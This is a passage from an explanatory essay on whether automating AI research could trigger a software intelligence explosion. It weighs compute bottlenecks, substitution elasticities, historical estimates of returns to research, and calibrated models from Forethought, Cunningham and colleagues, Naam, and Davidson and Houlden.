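| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row matches the research cycle that was half waiting because the two formulas are the same at ρ = −1. The value of ρ hardly affects the result with ten times the labour, but almost entirely determines it with a hundred thousand times. Forethought puts estimates of ρ from other industries between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

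Progress wouldn't stay at the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Once AI labour is abundant, research effort grows only as fast as experimental compute. Compute then limits progress as the number of researchers does in human-driven research, and the growth rate settles at r times the growth rate of compute.

Suppose a company's staff and chips have both been doubling every year, ρ is −0.2 and λ is 1. Unlimited AI labour then arrives overnight. By the growth equation, the company makes about five years' worth of its usual progress in the first year, 1.6 years' worth in the second and 1.2 in the third. It eventually returns to its old pace, five years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A hard shortage of chips thus leads to lasting, steady progress, which may be no faster than before. If chip purchases stop, progress fades, even when r is above 1.

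In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if ρ is below zero and the number of chips is fixed, an intelligence explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed team of people could then cause an explosion without AI.

At ρ = 0, research effort is F = L^a·K^(1−a). Suppose AI does all the thinking, so that L = C·A, where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Putting this into the growth equation gives

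Ȧ = δ · (C^a·K^(1−a))^λ · A^(1+aλ−β)

The growth rate rises by itself if the exponent on A is above 1, which requires aλ > β, or

a·r > 1

With equal weights, r must therefore be above 2. This has the same form as the condition for partly automated research, s·r > 1, except that chips now supply the part that AI labour doesn't. At r = 1.2, progress would keep accelerating if research depended only on thinking. With equal weights and all compute doubling yearly, it would instead settle at three doublings a year, a lasting intermediate regime. If ρ is above zero, thinking can replace experiments well enough that the condition is again r > 1.

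Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how replaceable the two inputs are, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

### Getting more from the same chips

One of Forethought's objections to such a ceiling is that chips matter to research only because they run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments then grows with A, as AI labour does. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any value of ρ, so the ceiling disappears and the condition is again r > 1.

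This works only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative. Some methods help small models and fail on large ones, and others only start to work once a model is capable enough. Whitfill and Wu therefore also consider a version in which the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a test and for the final training run in the same proportion, so they don't change E. The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, x is 1,000. That would be a large one-time gain, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed x, however large, doesn't change the condition for an explosion. Smaller tests can sustain acceleration only if AI keeps finding ways to shrink them further.

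Forethought expects abundant AI labour to choose and design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. If these gains eventually run out, they too raise the speed of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely, but they could still be large.

Forethought also has a historical argument against the near-frontier version. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck across the whole field, but weaker evidence about any single company, which could have maintained its number of large tests by spending more. A company short of such tests could also stop enlarging its final training runs and improve its algorithms at a smaller scale.

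Forethought has other reasons for expecting ρ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Most estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, while full automation could change it by many factors of ten. They also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, and fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. There may also be several routes to better AI, and it would be enough for one of them to avoid heavy use of chips.

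Based on these considerations and conversations with AI researchers, Forethought judges that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because a maximum speed-up below ten seems implausible. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has observed, and a sceptic could accept the lower ceiling. Forethought adds that values of ρ within this range give similar speed-ups until AI labour has grown by several factors of ten. In the table, however, a thousandfold increase in labour already gives a speed-up of 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other. In 2025, Forethought's overall estimate was a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise a hundred-thousandfold within a year without new hardware.

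### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the maximum speed-up from the opposite direction, by imagining three companies with the same total compute but very different researchers.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
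| Quality | All at today's median | Similar to today's mix | All among the world's best |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers who think fifty times as fast as people, which gives them fifty years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp represents a similar change in the opposite direction. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work. They argue that if having fewer, slower and less capable researchers slows research at least tenfold, having more, faster and better ones should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp's research would be about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp's.

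SlowCorp has only a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many. To try to treat parallel copies fairly, they choose exponents for duplicated work that make either change worth a factor of only about three. Before any gain in quality, AutomatedCorp then has about 160 times NormalCorp's labour, from fifty times the speed and about three times the useful numbers. With equal weights, the production function gives a speed-up of about 13 at ρ = 0 and 7 at ρ = −0.2. So a speed-up of 20 requires either a large contribution from better researchers or experiments that matter less than equal weights imply.

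SlowCorp may lose more from some of its disadvantages than AutomatedCorp gains from the corresponding advantages. People spend much of a week's work getting started, and Greenblatt and Lifland accept that cutting the time from a year to a week probably hurts more than extending it to fifty years helps. A few excellent researchers may also matter more than a high average, in which case SlowCorp loses more by having none than AutomatedCorp gains by having only excellent ones.

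A more damaging objection is that companies may already have balanced their spending on researchers and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. In the production function with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, cutting labour to a thirty-second slows progress about tenfold, while multiplying it by 32 speeds progress up only 3.2 times. SlowCorp could therefore be badly slowed even if the maximum speed-up from extra labour were less than sixfold.

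Greenblatt and Lifland reply that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, yet both researchers and chips remain useful. They argue that if the two were in balance only within a narrow range, the field should have left that range long ago. They also imagine aliens who think fifty times slower than we do and whose researchers are only as good as our median. These aliens could wrongly argue that better labour stops helping beyond their own level.

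The growth in compute is strong evidence against a low ρ in the simple formula, but weaker evidence against the near-frontier version, because training runs grew along with research compute. The alien example shows that people have no general reason to think they are at a special point, but particular facts could give them one. AI companies compete hard for both researchers and chips, which suggests that adding only one of them is not yet nearly useless. The companies have also adapted their methods to their present mix of researchers and chips, so SlowCorp might do much better if it had always worked under its constraints.

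The comparison also doesn't resolve the waiting problem. AutomatedCorp seems to have time for a five-year training run within its fifty years, but in calendar time the run would have to finish in about five weeks, using fifty times as many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to disregard this apparent advantage.

Even if it is right, a factor of 20 is only an initial speed-up, but it could have large effects by itself. Greenblatt and Lifland think that with a speed-up above 20, returns are unlikely to be so poor that a year brings less than three years' worth of overall AI progress. The growth equation gives a similar result for algorithms alone. With compute doubling yearly and λ = 1, a twentyfold speed-up that immediately starts to fade still brings 4.4 years' worth of algorithmic progress in the first year.

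### Work that AI can't do

AI may remain unable to do some research tasks. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which production requires many tasks and machines gradually take over more of them. If doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another, the tasks left to people hold back total output, however productive the machines become. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

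Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the model to AI research. Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do, and suppose AI does the rest in unlimited quantity. The researchers can then concentrate on the remaining tasks. If half the tasks remain, each gets twice as many people. If the tasks can't replace each other at all, this doubles research output. If they can partly replace each other, the maximum increase is

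(1/h)^(1 + 1/|ρ|)

where ρ is negative and now measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli's central value corresponds to ρ of about −0.64. Output can then rise at most sixfold when half the tasks are left to people, and about 370-fold when a tenth are left.

If h stops falling, whether at a tenth or even a thousandth, the maximum is permanent. Research effort can then grow only as fast as the human staff, and progress settles permanently at the rate it would have if people did everything, though from a higher level of efficiency.

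Human work only delays a runaway if each improvement in AI shrinks the remainder fast enough. Tadepalli assumes that h falls as A^(−μ), so AI does ever more of the work without ever doing all of it. If AI labour grows in proportion to A, progress runs away with no new staff or chips when both of these hold:

r > 1 and r·μ·(1 + 1/|ρ|) > 1

At r = 1.2, each doubling of A must remove at least a fifth of the work still left to people if ρ takes Tadepalli's central value, and about 44% if tasks can't substitute for each other at all. AI labour must also need less compute, because otherwise automating more tasks only spreads the same chips over more work. Reducing that compute isn't enough without further automation, because the tasks left to people would still limit research.

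So full automation isn't necessary for a runaway, although Aghion, Jones and Jones stressed its importance for explosive economic growth. The result depends on μ staying constant, which is doubtful if the last tasks are also the hardest. Cunningham and colleagues say AI might continue to lack research "taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. But AI systems can often test a change to an AI system and see the result quickly, which makes much of AI research easier for them to learn than research that depends on slow physical experiments. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow progress.

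Tadepalli's model also covers only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out experimental compute and training runs, so either could still prevent a runaway even when both conditions hold.

### Growth spurts

A similar bottleneck inside the algorithms causes the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI improves only some of the processes needed to train a model. If two such processes have efficiencies A₁ and A₂, their costs add up, and overall efficiency is given by

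1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps improve only A₂. If both start at 2, A equals 1. If AI then raises A₂ tenfold, A rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, just as thinking ten times faster sped up a research cycle that was half waiting 1.8-fold. A can't pass 2 until somebody improves A₁, however far A₂ rises.

The feedback weakens as A₂ rises. A 1% rise in A₂ raises A by 1% times the second process's share of total cost, which is 50% at the start, 9% after the tenfold gain and 1% after a hundredfold gain. Further improvements to A₂ therefore do less and less to produce the better models that would improve A₂ again. The falling share also slows the growth of A directly. For overall efficiency to accelerate, Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires the feedback on A₂ to have a total elasticity above 1.5 at the start and above about 1.9 after the tenfold gain.

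During a spurt, the growth rate can rise with no new chips or staff, as it would at the start of a lasting runaway. Telling the two apart requires knowing which parts of the work AI was improving and what share of the total cost the other parts made up. If AI later learns to improve A₁, another spurt can begin, and the plateau will have been only a delay. If it never does, the people working on A₁ set the long-run pace.

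## Historical data: how much progress more research effort has bought

Most of the conditions for runaway progress depend on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. AI has not yet done all the research, so estimates of r have to come from past research by people.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When people do the research and progress has reached its steady pace, the growth equation gives g = r·g_L, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

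The division is exact only when both growth rates are steady. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that it also works fairly well when effort keeps rising and λ is large. It can mislead when λ is small, meaning that extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. The growth equation implies that a gap between the actual growth rate and the steady one closes at a rate of about λ·g_L. If effort doubles every year, the gap halves in one year at λ = 1 and in four years at λ = 0.25. Until the gap closes, the division mixes lasting returns with temporary ones.

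This happened with Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its efficiency, meaning how little computing it needs to play at a given strength, grew by 55% a year. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of test runs its developers completed per day, which grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4. When they fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements of the engine's strength, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and a λ of only 0.39. With those values, the growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Much of the measured progress therefore came from easy early gains and from a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network.

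### Falling research productivity

The best-known work of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper that discusses self-improving systems, they found rising research effort and falling research productivity (the growth that a given amount of research effort brings) across a range of industries, products and firms.

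Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Over the period, effort rose nearly thirtyfold and productivity about two and a half times. Dividing productivity growth by effort growth gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' central estimate corresponds to about 0.32. At an r of 0.3, research effort has to rise tenfold for productivity to double.

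Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, so r could be above or below 1. Forethought cites estimates that r was about 7 for computer hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it thinks these may be somewhat too high. If λ is 1, an r of 7 implies a β of about 0.14, so ideas still got harder to find in hardware, but slowly.

The US figures are also less secure than 67 years of data would suggest. Bloom and colleagues had no direct count of researchers, so they divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to these data, they got an r of about 0.25 but couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation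 was 0.974, and the 67 yearly observations gave about as much information as three independent ones for telling λ and β apart. These data therefore can't establish that research drove the growth, though they don't show that research is useless either.

Matching research to its results is hard in any field. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they gave up because they couldn't count all the research that had contributed to it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

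### Estimates for software

Software is closer to AI research than the whole economy is. Besides Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (specifically, how much data a system needs), SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true), and linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under a set of limits). They measured effort in these four fields by counting the people who published papers on each.

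| Field | r by simple division | Fitted r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Stockfish | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |

(The range for Stockfish follows from its standard error.)

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate rests on a rough inference, because Erdil and colleagues had no separate measurement of how fast the algorithms improved. They combined a study's finding that better algorithms had helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

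For each field other than Stockfish, the estimate of r combines a single figure for efficiency growth with a very wide starting assumption, centred on 1 and running from about 0.03 to 38. That one figure narrows the range a great deal, but it can't be used to test whether the growth equation describes the field, and the narrowed ranges mean little if it doesn't.

The estimates also depend on who is counted as a researcher. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted researchers who published papers on both vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). A narrow count like this starts from a low base and grows faster than a count of everyone in computer vision would, so the broader count would give a higher r. The right choice depends on whose ideas improved vision systems, which the data don't show.

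The best data come from Stockfish, where the effect of research effort is statistically significant (p = 0.004). But developers may run more tests when the engine seems easy to improve, in which case progress would also cause effort. Because each test uses computing power, this estimate mostly measures the return to experiments. We can learn little from it about what more thinking would achieve on the same machines.

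### The case that r is above 1

In Forethought's 2025 report on automating AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from the estimate for computer vision and mention that Epoch AI, in a preliminary analysis, found r to be at least as high for language models. They also make a rough estimate that r is about 4 for algorithms of all kinds. They base this on the median class of algorithm improving by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They warn that the assumptions behind this estimate are questionable.

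They then adjust for gains that these measurements leave out. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for particular purposes, multiplies the benefit of better basic training, as do methods that make a model run faster. They think including these gains could double r, and counting new capabilities, rather than just reaching old ones with less compute, could double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

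Eth and Davidson's last adjustment lowers their estimate instead of raising it, because all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Each increase let researchers try algorithms that work only at the new scale, and some of those were easy to find. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale where they had already found the easy ideas. They also could not run more experiments by adding hardware. The adjustment brings the estimate to about 0.5 to 2, and they conclude that a software intelligence explosion is reasonably likely but far from certain.

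That range is centred on 1 on a scale of doublings. The upward adjustments could raise r fourfold and the downward one halves it, but all of them are judgements rather than measurements. Someone who accepted every measurement but thought that new capabilities added little, or that a fixed supply of chips mattered more, could reasonably put r below 1. Intensive work on fine-tuning language models is also recent, so some of its gains may be temporary, like the early gains that inflated the simple estimate for Stockfish.

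### How fast algorithms have improved

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues make a simpler calculation. They measure the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of researchers, experimental compute and AI labour, weighted by what companies spend on each. Nobody outside the companies knows these weights, but staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The weights therefore make little difference as long as AI labour was a small part of the total. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled every year, so r is 1.

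Estimates of the second number vary widely. The tripling comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) and applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates that cover every stage of development, 3.5-fold a year (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) and tenfold a year (Ho, 2026). Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the rate for pretraining rises with the size of the training run, from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models.

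The table applies the same formula to each rate to show how much r depends on which rate is used. If efficiency grows by a factor of x each year while effort triples, r is ln x / ln 3. The last column uses a doubling of effort instead, which is the low end of the estimates for staff growth.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples yearly | r if effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach, small scale) | 0.37 | 0.58 |
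| 2.5× (Gundlach, largest scale) | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 3.5× (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| 10× (Ho, 2026) | 2.10 | 3.32 |

The difference between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold is well within the uncertainty of such measurements, but it raises r from 0.83 to 1.14, crossing the boundary between steady and runaway progress.

The highest values are probably too high, because they combine a recent rate of progress with an older rate of growth in effort. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort has started to grow much faster than threefold a year, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency implies a smaller r than the table shows.

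### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues' finding affects more than one row of the table. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as the part of the improvement in AI that growth in training compute doesn't explain, because nobody observes it directly. This works if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. If it saves a larger proportion in large runs, some of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms would not have happened without more chips.

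Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer has more chips. While compute keeps growing, algorithms in this case seem to improve steadily, and the historical data could give a high r. If the developer stopped buying chips, progress would soon stop too, however many AI researchers there were.

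A less discouraging explanation for the same finding is that developers expected to have more chips every year, so they may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale and neglected the others. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips could change what they look for, and we could infer little about what they would find from the past bias towards large scale. The historical data isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because the leading developers have never had to work for long without getting more compute.

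Progress at small scale has been fast in at least one case. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, has fallen seven-hundredfold since 2019. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well above Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 1.5-fold for small models. The discrepancy may arise because a single well-known target attracts more optimisation than small models usually get, but it is a reason not to treat the lower figure as settled.

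### Whether thinking can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and chips can replace each other, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method assumes that a company buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute for its research. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, the company should use more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and it measures how easily one can replace the other. It is related to ρ in the production function by σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a σ below 1, like a ρ below zero, means that a shortage of chips limits progress.

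In the version that counts raw compute, the estimated σ was 2.58 (a ρ of about 0.6), which means compute and researchers can easily replace each other. In the version that counts near-frontier experiments, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be no use without extra experiments.

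An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that over several years wages double, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and both compute per employee and the size of a leading training run grow 2,000-fold. Labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and the company has responded very strongly, using 2,000 times as much compute per employee, which gives a σ of about 2.5. The result is different if we count experiments instead of compute. A near-frontier experiment now needs 2,000 times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs 200 times as much as before, or 100 times as much relative to wages. Yet the company still runs as many experiments per employee as it did at the start. It hasn't replaced any experiments with researchers, even though researchers have become relatively cheaper, which gives a σ of zero.

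The disagreement is therefore about whether tests on small models are informative enough. The data can't settle that, partly because of how Whitfill and Wu filled gaps in them. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the result for the version based on those experiments could be badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, although the two sources may define the categories differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

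The result for raw compute is less robust than it first appears. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, and σ was 2.30 when they used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, slightly below the value of 1 that separates their two conclusions. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12. With equal weights, unlimited AI labour could then speed up research on a fixed stock of chips by at most a factor of about 325. Using only the years from 2020 gave a σ of 1.49, but with a standard error of 0.67, this estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

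### From human researchers to AI

A more basic problem with the estimates of r is that the numbers of researchers and chips grew together. When both triple every year, the data show the combined effect of increasing both. Automation would instead greatly increase the supply of research labor while the number of chips rose much more slowly.

In computer vision, counting compute as a research input could lower the estimate of r from 1.45 to 0.91. The higher estimate counts only authors. Efficiency grew by 1.33 doublings a year, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 0.92 doublings a year. Training compute for notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least two doublings. If experimental compute in vision grew by two doublings a year and had the same weight as labour, total research effort grew by 1.46 doublings a year, which gives the lower r. If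 compute then stopped growing, doubling the number of researchers would raise efficiency by only 0.46 doublings. The weights and the growth of compute in vision are guesses, but leaving compute out is a less plausible assumption.

Headcount is a poor measure even of the human part of research effort. PitchBook, the business database that Whitfill and Wu used, doesn't distinguish researchers from sales staff, so a company that hired salespeople faster than scientists would seem to get less from its research than it really did. If a laboratory triples its staff but the newcomers are less able, so that useful effort only doubles, then an r that appears to be 1 is really 1.58. If better tools let each researcher accomplish more every year, however, effort has grown faster than headcount, and the true r is lower than it appears. Some recent gains may not have come from researchers' ideas. Cunningham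 and colleagues cite the argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and if companies bought that data, its cost belongs in research effort too.

All of these calculations treat an hour of AI work as interchangeable with some amount of human work. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly so that they can apply the human record to AI. It could be wrong in either direction. AI systems might keep finding improvements that people would miss, in which case estimates from the human record would be too low. They might also run out of the kinds of ideas they are good at finding and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues report people have often observed when AI systems optimise algorithms on their own.

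The companies could narrow some of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would help to show how much weight thinking has in research, but would be much less useful for estimating ρ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort 1.47-fold at a ρ of 0.6 and 1.33-fold at a ρ of −1, and few managers could reliably tell those gains apart. Yet with unlimited AI labour on the same chips, research effort would grow without limit at a ρ of 0.6 but could never more than double at a ρ of −1. An experiment would have to increase labour far more than twofold, with compute fixed, to distinguish these cases, which is easier to do with AI labour than with people.

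## Calibrated models: what the estimates imply when put together

Until someone runs an experiment on that scale, the best substitute is to put the existing estimates into a model and see which side of the threshold the result falls on. Several people have done this since 2025, using much the same historical record. Their answers differ partly because each had to guess a number that nobody has measured.

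### Productivity gained per capability point

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Every term is an elasticity, with compute and human labour held fixed.

They use their historical estimate of 1 for the return to research. They measure capability with the ECI, treating each point as the same percentage gain. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives 6.5 for the third term, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points and tripling it adds about 7. This assumes that better algorithms raise the score the same way more compute does, which is doubtful if some algorithms only help in large training runs. Still, the number roughly fits past progress. If efficiency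 triples every year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, the score should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, a little more than the 14 that Epoch AI measured.

With these values, the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching its researchers from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made them about 15% more productive.

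Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in a survey published with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching that threshold over the same 16 points would have required about a tenfold uplift.

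Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures how much faster people do their tasks, not how much research output rises, and output rises by less when research also needs experiments. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has that weight in research, quadrupling labour raises output only 1.6-fold, and the gain per point falls from 9% to about 3%.

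An error in the return to research could reverse the conclusion. At 9% per point, the condition would hold if r were above about 1.8 instead of 1. If research effort tripled every year, efficiency would have to grow about sevenfold a year for r to reach 1.8. Of the estimates in the previous section, only Ho's tenfold figure is large enough.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points are probably worth more than the earliest ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A researcher gains nothing from a model that writes slightly better sentences, but might save a day with one that can finish an experiment unaided.

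They also suggest another way to calculate the middle term, which helps explain why it should rise. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the term equals γ·S, where S is the share of that budget spent on running AI for research. The factor γ compares the value of a more capable model with the value of more copies of the same one. Existing studies put it between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point. As companies spend more of their budgets on AI labour, S rises, and each gain in capability affects more of the research.

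By this formula, at a γ of 0.3, a company would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold of 15% per point. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget would leave it slightly short. The formula also implies that a company already getting 9% per point spends between 29% and 58% of its budget this way, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. So either the fourfold uplift is too high, or γ is higher than these studies suggest. The estimates of γ combine two older studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, so they could easily be wrong.

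Two of the authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of capability on algorithmic progress, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why Naam finds a wider gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gave a more sceptical estimate in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He thinks, based on current data, that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.8 times on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough, because returns diminish at every step from more research to better AI.

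The two estimates are closer than they look. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, a five- to tenfold gap means that each ECI point raises research productivity by 1.5% to 3%, an uplift of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over 16 points. Naam derives his range from his own model, but correcting the Anthropic survey's estimate for labour's one-third weight is enough to bring it down to the top of that range. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about the extent to which faster engineering produces more research.

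Naam's main evidence that benchmark gains translate poorly to real research comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, and July's results were no better than the average for the period. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam would have expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to manage tasks of about four hours at that success rate. If benchmark gains carry over this badly, a one-point gain in ECI helps research less than it seems to.

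These records measure how long AI can work alone, but the strength of the loop depends on how much more research gets done. A system that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still multiply a researcher's output, and it can become much more useful without working alone for longer, for instance if each correction takes less time.

In a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that most models of an explosion overestimate the value of running many AI agents in parallel. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents solves many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. In the growth equation, this means a low λ and therefore a low r. How much this matters depends on what research consists of. A laboratory with a thousand separate ideas to test can use a thousand agents without needing them to solve one hard problem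 together. But if progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, a thousand agents may achieve little more than ten would. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data on this than he would like.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also estimated a model of self-improvement. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noah Smith's post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). This supports Naam's view that returns diminish, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

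### The first year after full automation

Cunningham et al. and Naam estimate the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the research. Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all of the research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They suppose that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They also assume that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

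The outcome depends mainly on three uncertain inputs, which they draw at random from wide ranges.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace | 8 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 factors of ten | about 10 |

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden relied partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers averaged a fivefold speed-up of AI progress as a whole. If software accounts for half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software would improve about ten times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the implied figure was 28.

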